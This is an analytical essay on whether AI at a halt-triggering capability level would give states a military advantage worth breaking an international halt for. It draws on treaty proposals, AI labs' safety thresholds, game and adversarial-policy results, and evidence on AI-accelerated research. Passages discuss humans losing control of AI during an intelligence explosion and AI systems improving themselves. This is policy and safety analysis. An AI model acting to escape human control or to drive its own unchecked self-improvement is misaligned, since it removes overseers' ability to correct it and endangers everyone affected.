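# Whether AI at the level that would trigger a halt would give a real military advantage

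## Halt thresholds and what military advantage means

A halt on frontier AI is an agreement between governments to stop training AI systems more capable than a stated limit, called the halt threshold. Frontier systems are the most capable ones at a given time, and training is the process that produces a new one, using many chips and a lot of electricity. People who want a halt mostly fear that developers will build a system nobody can control. In a capability-triggered halt, development continues until some system shows a specific dangerous ability, called the trigger capability. Candidates include finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software and doing AI research without human help.

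A common objection is that states would break a halt agreement just as it took effect, because AI at the level that triggers the halt would give them a military advantage. Defection here means continuing or resuming the forbidden development, openly or in secret, while others keep to the halt. The strength of the objection depends on how valuable the advantage would actually be and how valuable governments believe it would be.

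No such treaty exists. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. A dialogue is much less than a halt, so proposals are the only guide to what a halt would look like.

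### Two proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed legal text for a halt, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in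 2025, outside a monitored facility. Existing models would stay in use, and the halt could last for decades.

This limit is on computing power rather than capability because inspectors can count chips. Nobody knows what scale of training will produce a dangerous ability, so the MIRI group chose a conservative number. The group wants to halt development before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, since such a system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

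A compute ceiling is a proxy for capability, and the models that fit under it can become more capable as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), also from MIRI, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would therefore fit under the ceiling in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

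The other proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, sets the threshold for its main halt much higher. Published in July 2026, it is a year-by-year scenario of what its authors think the world should do, a course they call Plan A. They stress that the scenario is not a prediction, and they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to the summary that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published with an interview of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director.

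In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, they stop all large-scale AI research for about six months. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at what the authors call top-expert-dominating AI, meaning a model that surpasses human scientists in every domain. They hold the ceiling there until about 2040, while researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe.

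The MIRI draft would stop training below the level of models already on the market, while Plan A would stop it at a level that would have transformed what most armed forces think a computer can do. An argument about military advantage that works against one threshold may be weak against the other.

### What could trip a halt

Plan A leaves governments to list the capabilities that are too dangerous to permit. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling disagreements over that list, beyond bargaining and threats between the two presidents. The closest thing to a worked-out trigger is in the safety policies of frontier AI companies.

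OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level.

One of Anthropic's chemical and biological levels, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In the safety report it released with its Claude Mythos 5 model in June 2026, the company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but conceded that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

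A trigger could also be based on AI research itself, such as a sustained doubling of its pace, so that two years of progress happen in one. As of early October 2026, no developer had publicly declared that such a threshold had been reached.

Reaching one of these levels does not trigger a halt. After it declared Astra Critical, OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and, two days later, began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A company's policy also binds only that company, so a competitor or a foreign government can carry on. But the levels do show how a treaty might define its trigger, and how difficult that would be.

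OpenAI's cyber definition covers a model that breaks into hardened systems unaided. That ability is a reason to stop if the worry is losing control of AI, but military planners would also see a weapon that any intelligence service would like to own. The demonstration that triggers a halt therefore also gives states a reason to defect from it, and the better the trigger is at picking out dangerous systems, the stronger that reason becomes. Barnett makes the general point that military and economic pressure can push even a state that regulates AI well at home towards more advanced systems, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

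The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by halting development before anyone has seen the tempting capability. That was easier to imagine in November 2025, when the draft could describe existing AI as safe to leave in use. A halt signed after Astra would take effect with a Critical-level cyber model already trained.

### Using the model, or training past it

"The advantage of defecting" can mean the gain from using AI that is already at the threshold or the gain from training past the threshold to something stronger. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause, makes a similar distinction between the risk of having a model in use and the risk of training one whose properties nobody yet knows.

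In most cases, a state that used AI at the threshold would not be defecting. Both proposals let existing models run, and Plan A also calls for other countries to catch up to the ceiling. Barnett gives a practical reason for allowing this. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run, and its files are so easy to copy that no state could prove to another that it had deleted them all. If a military can lawfully use the model it has, that model's usefulness is no reason to break the halt, and for a state that is ahead it may even be a reason to keep the halt.

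The state that is behind has a different incentive. If an American model triggers the halt by passing the test before any Chinese model does, freezing both countries where they stand would leave only the United States with the capability. China would then be tempted to train up to the threshold, and the United States to train beyond it. Plan A addresses China's temptation by spreading the technology. The MIRI draft does less to address it, because its ban on large training runs applies to leader and follower alike, though it acknowledges that the agreement would cede the American lead in the longer run.

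A state that defects gains most by training past the threshold, and how much it gains depends on whether it does so secretly or openly. A secret project has to run on hidden chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), reports the scenario team's estimate that a country could conceal about 1.5% of its existing chips, and that a project on that scale would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate deserves some caution, because *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects. An open breakout is faster. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a deal collapsed after some years, the parties might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had when they stopped, which is why Plan A calls for them to destroy the data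 centres built in the meantime.

The two gains are hard to separate for one trigger capability, AI research. A model that can do AI research is at the threshold, but using it can take developers past the threshold, because it can improve training methods just by running. Barnett suspects that the incentive to build such models may be especially strong, since their danger is less apparent than that of a model that attacks things directly. The transparency supplement puts AI research in its own "extreme risk" tier for the same reason, and allows it only inside jointly monitored research data centres.

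The distinction also matters for evidence, because people can test what a model at the threshold does for an attacker or a logistics officer but cannot test a superintelligence that does not exist. Evidence that armies are slow to adopt today's AI does not show that superintelligence would be useless to them. Likewise, a Critical-level cyber model might not win wars even if superintelligence would overwhelm any opponent.

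### From a model to a military advantage

"Military advantage" is also too vague a term to argue about. It can mean anything from a first-mover advantage, which is any benefit a state gains by having a capability before its rivals do, to a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. To gain any advantage between these extremes, a state has to have the model, field it, achieve an effect against an enemy who adapts, and stay ahead long enough to benefit.

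Having the model is the only one of these that a halt directly controls. Even then, a leading country would find it hard to remain the only one with the model, because AI knowledge spreads to other countries through publication, copying, hiring or theft. The transparency supplement gives a very rough guess that 14% of progress in training methods would leak even under a regime that locked researchers inside guarded data centres, and about 67% if research were fully public.

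Adoption is the process by which armed forces turn an available technology into equipment, training and doctrine they can fight with. Fielding time is the time between having a capability and having it in use across the forces that need it, and it varies greatly with the task. A single intelligence unit could start using a model that finds software flaws almost at once, but a model that designs better aircraft doesn't help pilots until a factory has built the aircraft.

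The enemy also adapts. A software flaw stops being useful to an attacker when the software's owner repairs it, and the owner may have found it with a similar model. Adversaries can also disconnect networks, disperse forces or go back to older equipment, though these measures have drawbacks for them.

The last requirement is time. A lead is how many months before its rival a state reaches a given capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's level, and it differs from the lead whenever the leader stops or speeds up. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer.

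Suppose a state has a model at month 0 and fields it at month *F*. Its rival gets an equal model at month *C* and needs another *G* months to field it, or finds a defence that doesn't require an equal model at month *D*. The state then holds an unanswered advantage from month *F* until month *C + G* or month *D*, whichever comes first. As an invented example, if each side takes 24 months to field its model and the rival takes 12 months to catch up, the advantage lasts from month 24 to month 36. If the rival finds a defence at month 20, the state never gains an unanswered advantage.

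Slow adoption does not by itself erase an edge. If both sides are equally slow, the edge arrives later and lasts just as long. The delay gives the defender time, but that helps only if a defence can be found.

The dispute over whether states would defect comes down to three questions:

1. How large is the edge? It could be anything from a modest gain in efficiency to a decisive strategic advantage.
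2. How long does it last, once the rival starts to copy and adapt?
3. Do leaders judge its size and duration correctly when they decide?

The critic of Plan A raises doubts about all three. The critic puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months, and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink, whether AI will advance fast enough for eight months to bring across-the-board dominance, and whether Beijing would see such dominance coming. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the case that China would want a deal would be significantly weaker, although the United States might then want one more.

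## The case that the advantage would be small

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain real military advantages, but smaller ones than most people expect. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable humans. Weisiger takes no position on whether AGI is near. He assumes it arrives and considers the two ways it could beat human commanders, by making better decisions and making them faster.

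### Better decisions

In any highly competitive setting, opponents learn to avoid being predictable. They use what game theorists call a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several options with set probabilities. No single plan beats all of the options, so Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would be defeated a significant share of the time, and would suffer some losses when it won.

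Suppose an attacker can advance by two routes, and the defender has enough reserves to guard only one. An attack always succeeds on the unguarded route and succeeds 20% of the time on the guarded one. If the defender picks a route by tossing a coin, the attacker wins 60% of the time whichever route it takes. Greater intelligence can't improve those odds by predicting the defender's choice, because a coin toss is random. But the attacker can win more often by changing the situation. If it intercepts the order that sends out the reserves, it wins every time. If it invents a weapon that raises its chance on the guarded route to 80%, it wins 90% of the time. Weisiger's point therefore holds for an AI that is only a better general, but is much weaker for one that is also a better spy or engineer.

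Results from games only partly support Weisiger. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI to play an online strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, losing 26% of its games against one and 36% against the other, which is the pattern Weisiger predicts. But an edge of this size adds up over a campaign. A side that wins 74% of its battles has about a 92% chance of winning at least four out of seven, if the battles are independent. Hidden information also doesn't always protect the weaker player. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced an AI for Stratego, a board wargame in which players conceal the identity of their pieces, and it beat the most decorated human player in the game's history by a large margin. Games have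 fixed rules, so we can't tell from either result how large the edge would be in a war.

Weisiger's main historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the French and British about where its main attack would come, so they sent forces into the Low Countries while the Germans advanced through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had realized this sooner and diverted those forces, they could have encircled the German army. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. This seems right, but Weisiger does not estimate how much AGI would improve the odds, and a leader who would refuse to go to war with a 50% chance of winning might accept an 80% chance.

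An AI commander might also have blind spots. Current systems solve hard problems and then fail at basic ones, and Weisiger thinks there is a significant risk that a motivated enemy could find such failures in a military AGI, especially when it is new. The best evidence comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to play against KataGo, an AI that plays Go better than any human. The programs won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into blunders, and human experts could learn the trick and use it unaided. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat them all. These are fairly old results about narrow programs. The researchers could also practise against KataGo freely, which an enemy could not do with a guarded military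 system. But the trick worked on other strong Go programs without further training, so an enemy might be able to practise on a similar model of its own.

On the physical battlefield, modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place. Defenders disperse, take cover and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate all this might find the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects those losses would still be heavy.

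He thinks cyberattacks are the area where AGI is most likely to outperform humans by a wide margin. Even there, he doubts that AGI could leave an enemy defenceless, partly because it would have no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to a network. This exception is a problem for the sceptics, because cyber ability is a leading candidate for the capability that would trigger a halt.

### Faster decisions

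Some forecasters expect superhuman speed to produce a wonder weapon, a term from the research organisation RAND for a sudden AI-enabled breakthrough that gives its owner an overwhelming advantage. It might be a cyberattack that disarms the enemy completely, or surveillance that reveals everything on the battlefield. Weisiger accepts that such a weapon would change war dramatically, but he doesn't think it would make it rational to attack a nuclear power's core interests, since a single surviving warhead could do intolerable damage. James Fearon makes a similar argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and great powers also fight over lesser interests, so Weisiger considers conventional war separately.

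He grants that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defences that would stop a human attacker. But the enemy would respond, as both sides did in Ukraine when drones became more important and they invested in jamming and simple netting. Each side targets whatever gives the other an advantage, and no system survives for long under the firepower of two advanced armies. An army fighting with AGI would have to keep replacing its drones and other equipment, so the rate of resupply would limit what the AGI could achieve.

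How much this reduces the advantage depends on the opponent. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armies that use it well and weaker ones, which was already obvious in the Iraq War. Against an advanced military without AGI, he expects real but smaller gains. Many of the benefits of speed, he says, will be available well before AGI, and the rival could have those too. He allows for larger benefits in the longer term, but his example favours the defence, because well-supplied positions that use advanced AI would become even harder to take.

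Given the concession about weaker armies, a great power that mainly wanted to defeat a weaker neighbour could accept everything Weisiger says and still want to defect from a halt.

Finally, a state can win on the battlefield and still not get what it went to war for. The United States had ample military force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because no message is good enough to make people act against their core interests, and people who suspect they are hearing propaganda may resist harder. He thinks even a state with a nuclear monopoly might not win everyday disputes, given how often nuclear powers have struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. This argument is persuasive about occupying a country but less so about sinking a fleet or forcing a rival to back down in a crisis,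 where the winner doesn't have to govern anyone afterwards.

### A rival that is slightly behind

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think there may be no single decisive step in AI capability, whereas people who favour racing seem to imagine a level that gives its owner dominance over everyone at the level below. If capability came in numbered levels, an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Similarly, a very advanced AI could be overwhelming against a country with today's AI, but not against one whose AI is only slightly worse.

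This argument is a good reply to anyone who pictures a future AI fighting a present-day army, because the other army will have improved too. But it fits an open race, where the rival keeps improving, better than a halt. Under a halt, a state that complies stays at the same level, so a secret defector's lead grows until somebody notices. The gap could reach level 30 against level 15 if the defector progresses fast enough on hidden chips and stays hidden long enough.

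Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe for the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed slowly, so "at least in the short-term" AI may not speed up manufacturing enough to give its owner dominance. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI is an information technology, so it has to be integrated with hardware before it has any military effect.

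If this is right, a state would need a very large lead in AI, perhaps large enough to give it new kinds of weapons that undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could prevent that by stealing the leader's model, training their own models on its outputs, or sabotaging or bombing its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is an open question whether anyone could get that far ahead, and concede that none of their points is conclusive.

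An obvious way to get that far ahead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. They reply that an explosion would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. That may be true, but the risk of losing control is a reason to fear the technology, not a reason to think its military effect would be small. The risk would restrain only leaders who took it seriously.

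They summarise their case with illustrative payoffs for a state deciding whether to race:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 (at first 4) | 1 (at first 2) |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because of the danger of catastrophe. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is less likely than racers believe. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

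By their own numbers, though, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. If the chance that the rival races is *p*, racing is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*p*, so any suspicion that the rival will race favours racing. If racing alone were worth 2, a state would do better to hold back as long as *p* was below one half. With payoffs like these, a halt can hold only if the advantage of racing alone, minus its risks, is worth strictly less than mutual restraint.

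Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers. They also argue that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that enforcement could make defection less attractive.

### Size, delay and duration

"The advantage would be small" combines three claims. The first, about size, is that AI would not change the outcome of a war much, even once an army was using it. The second, about delay, is that fielding AI would take a long time. The third, about duration, is that rivals would soon match the AI or find a way to counter it. Weisiger's points about randomising, prepared defences and occupation are about size, and his point about counter-innovation is also about duration. The shortage of hardware limits the size of the advantage at first, but it only delays the advantage if a country can build more factories.

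A sceptic can accept one of these claims and reject the others. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) expect AI's largest military effects to take decades to arrive, as electricity's did, possibly not until around the 2050s. But they expect those effects to be profound, and they deny that countries which fall behind inevitably catch up. They think countries with a strong industrial base in a technology benefit most from it, as Britain benefited more than Russia when armed forces adopted electricity. They also expect AI to raise industrial output, which weakens the claim that AI cannot ease hardware limits.

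Ding and Dafoe were arguing against a possibility that the political scientist Michael Horowitz described in 2018. He wrote that if commercial AI resembles military AI, it may spread quickly to armed forces around the world, and first-mover advantages would be hard to keep. His claim is about how long an advantage would last, and it doesn't include the long delay that Ding and Dafoe expect. Combining the two views doesn't strengthen the case for a small advantage, because a delay that both rivals share only postpones the advantage.

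The claims also depend on different assumptions. The effect would be small only if defences remain possible against whatever the AI can devise. It would be slow only if the bottleneck is something AI does not speed up, such as training soldiers, and if the effect depends on wide adoption rather than on one unit with a few computers. It would be brief only if the follower keeps improving and the leader's AI does not extend the lead by itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposing view, that a lead of months could separate human-level AI from far superhuman AI, and that the leader could eventually keep its lead indefinitely. Someone who thinks the advantage would be brief has to reject this view, but someone who thinks it would be small could accept that the lead might be permanent and argue that it wouldn't be worth much.

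### Against a much stronger system

Most of the arguments that the advantage would be small assume AI of roughly human level using familiar weapons. Countermeasures work in Ukraine because both sides can invent them at about the same speed. A system that did ten years of military research in one year could introduce its next weapon before the enemy had countered the last one. The argument about a rival slightly behind has a similar weakness, because a six-month lead could mean a large gap in capability if progress were fast enough.

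The lesson of Afghanistan and Iraq assumes that an occupier depends on human soldiers and some cooperation from the population, but a state that policed with machines might need neither. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, because it could make coercion and manipulation more effective.

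Some steps in the argument are stronger. No intelligence can predict a truly random choice, although a stronger system would be better at finding out what the defender had chosen and at inventing a third route. Factories also take time to build, so resupply would probably limit even a superintelligence at first. It's hard to say whether blind spots would persist. KataGo had them despite being far better than any human at Go, but it could play only that game.

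Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2025 argument about capability levels, mention several of these doubts about a decisive advantage, including espionage and slow procurement. But they suggest that guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and they point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. The comparison makes it hard to be confident that superintelligence would fail, though it doesn't establish that it would succeed.

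Weisiger's reasons for doubting a large advantage would therefore mostly apply to a state that trained slightly past the MIRI draft's limit. They would apply less to a state that trained past Plan A's much higher ceiling, because its AI would be well beyond anything in the wars and armies on which he bases his argument.

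## The case that the advantage would be decisive

People who expect a decisive strategic advantage think the leading state would first use its AI to build much better AI. They think that if it had to fight at all, it would wait until its rivals had no real chance of winning. Sceptics mostly imagine a war between two armies, one of which has better AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and thought the answer depended largely on how fast AI improved. The first project would probably win if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, because a second project was unlikely to be going through the same change at the same time. If the change took decades, several projects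 could go through it together.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the rivalry between the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his claim that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", which he made on the condition that there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He allowed more time for the military effects, writing that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". A lead of months in AI could therefore be enough, though the leader might need years to turn it into military dominance.

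Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND discuss wonder weapons in their 2025 paper *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre told a Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI "might" produce one (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was an AI so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that its owner could launch "a splendid first cyber strike" and leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. That advantage is narrower than it sounds, because the enemy may still have missiles.

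*The three main doctrines* combines examples from RAND and Aschenbrenner into a longer list:

- new weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones
- defences that could stop a nuclear attack
- cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation
- huge, tightly coordinated drone swarms
- automated industry that greatly increases production
- "fog-of-war machines", which make information from the battlefield untrustworthy.

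Most of these need factories or laboratories as well as a clever design. Cyberattacks are the main exception.

### From the threshold to dominance

The argument that a defector from a halt would gain a decisive advantage has five steps:

1. The halt takes effect at about the point where AI can do AI research.
2. A state that defects therefore gets an AI research workforce, along with whatever that workforce goes on to build.
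3. Each new model is a better researcher than the last, so progress speeds up, and a lead of months becomes a large gap in capability.
4. The AI designs new weapons and plans their production.
5. The state uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down its rivals' AI programmes, and nobody ever catches up.

Whether the first step is true depends on the threshold. The MIRI draft would stop training well before AI could automate research, so a defector would have to make a lot of progress before the process started. The argument is strongest for a halt triggered by a doubling in the pace of AI research, because that halt would take effect just as the process was starting.

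To put numbers on the third step, suppose we measure capability in years of progress at the old pace. If two states in an open race follow the same path six months apart, the gap between them is the progress the leader made in the last six months. In a halt, a state that complies stands still, so the gap is all the progress the defector has made since it defected.

| Pace of the leader's research | Gap in a race, with a six-month lead | Gap after one year of undetected defection |
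|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 months | 1 year |
| 2 times as fast | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times as fast | 5 years | 10 years |

Aschenbrenner's claim corresponds to the bottom row of the middle column. If research runs ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the normal rate. But a rival that keeps going still reaches the leader's present level six months later, provided it can follow the same path. Faster research widens the gap in capability without lengthening the lead in time, so the leader would have to do something decisive within those six months or find a way to slow the rival down.

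A defector has more time, because its rival has stopped training. But a secret defector has few chips. The right-hand column assumes that it can match the stated pace on hidden hardware, whereas *AI 2040* estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. An open defector could use more chips, so the column fits that case better in this respect, but the rival would see the breakout and could resume training too.

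### No fixed line

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, centres his analysis in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* on the gap between rivals. He assesses a proposal that great powers should deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its development. The proposal assumes that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States reached superintelligence alone.

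Delaney points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold that would give supremacy to whichever side crossed it a week before the other. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power, however advanced both become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about a rival one level behind, but Delaney adds that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side has automated AI research. That side could then interfere with its rival's AI development while it builds up its own economy, industry and eventually armed forces.

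The argument relies heavily on that interference, because it would stop the follower from catching up six months later. It might not require new factories, since a cyberattack on a rival's training runs could be enough to turn a short lead into a long one.

The gap also depends on computing power. Delaney notes that a follower might steal the leader's models deep into an intelligence explosion, which would prevent a large lead, but that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and they leave the question open.

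A halt treaty has to draw a line somewhere, but if Delaney is right, crossing it would not by itself give a state much. A defector would gain a decisive advantage only if it stayed undetected or unanswered long enough for a large gap to open, so early detection could remove most of the advantage. But the other parties would have no obvious moment at which a violation became intolerable. Delaney mentions the possibility of "salami-slicing", in which a state adds chips and enlarges training runs so gradually that its rival never sees a clear reason to act.

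He also separates a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while suffering almost no harm. If its rival could still destroy a few of its cities, for example, a state could have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and it might choose not to use it. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment at about 70%. His main reason for doubting that the expectation would be correct is that even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons.

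### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Only the third step has much direct evidence, and most of it comes from one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company said then that it was "not there yet". In September it announced that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work, so the figure doesn't measure how much faster the research was going.

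Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate of just under double and described more than double as plausible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

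The main measurement is a trend in benchmark scores. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

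These numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look bigger than it is. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative.

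Five days after METR published, Anthropic changed its position. In a filing for its stock market listing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, which is one of the most likely triggers for a halt. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In the safety report for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

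A doubled pace is still a long way from an intelligence explosion. The clearest account of the difference comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Their basic condition is

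*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Here *a* is how much existing training methods help or hinder the discovery of better ones, *b* is how much better methods raise AI capability, and *c* is how much greater capability speeds up the discovery of methods. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. As an invented example, if *a* is 0.6 and *b* × *c* is 0.3, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If *b* × *c* rises to 0.5, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself.

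To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%. Over a ten-point gain, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly 4 times required. They add that the figure has been rising and that they can't rule out reaching 15% in the near future.

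METR's later finding doesn't overturn this estimate. Anthropic's computing power kept growing while its progress doubled, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if computing power stopped growing. That question is more relevant to a secret defector, which would have only roughly the chips it had managed to hide. A state that broke out openly could keep adding chips, so it could speed up even if the loop weren't self-sustaining.

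Several bottlenecks could also stop the loop from strengthening. AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments, and they may lack some human skills, such as judging which ideas are worth trying. Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents there spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. But this could ease quickly if agents needed less supervision. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

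The evidence therefore supports the start of the third step but not the rest of it. At twice the old pace, a six-month lead is worth a year of progress at the old pace, which is useful but far less than the gap between human-level and far superhuman AI. For a lead of months to cover that gap, the pace would have to rise several times further. It's hard to be confident that it won't, since some well-informed forecasters expected much less than a doubling. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

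The advantage also depends on who speeds up. If every leading developer doubled its pace, a lead of a given length would be worth more, but followers would not fall further behind in time. Anthropic defended its redactions partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, in the words of co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, a rival with good spies could copy much of the acceleration.

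### From better AI to better weapons

The fourth step assumes that AI which is very good at AI research will also be very good at weapons research. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities to keep going, so it could run fast and still leave a state with AI that is little better than before at other work, such as missile engineering.

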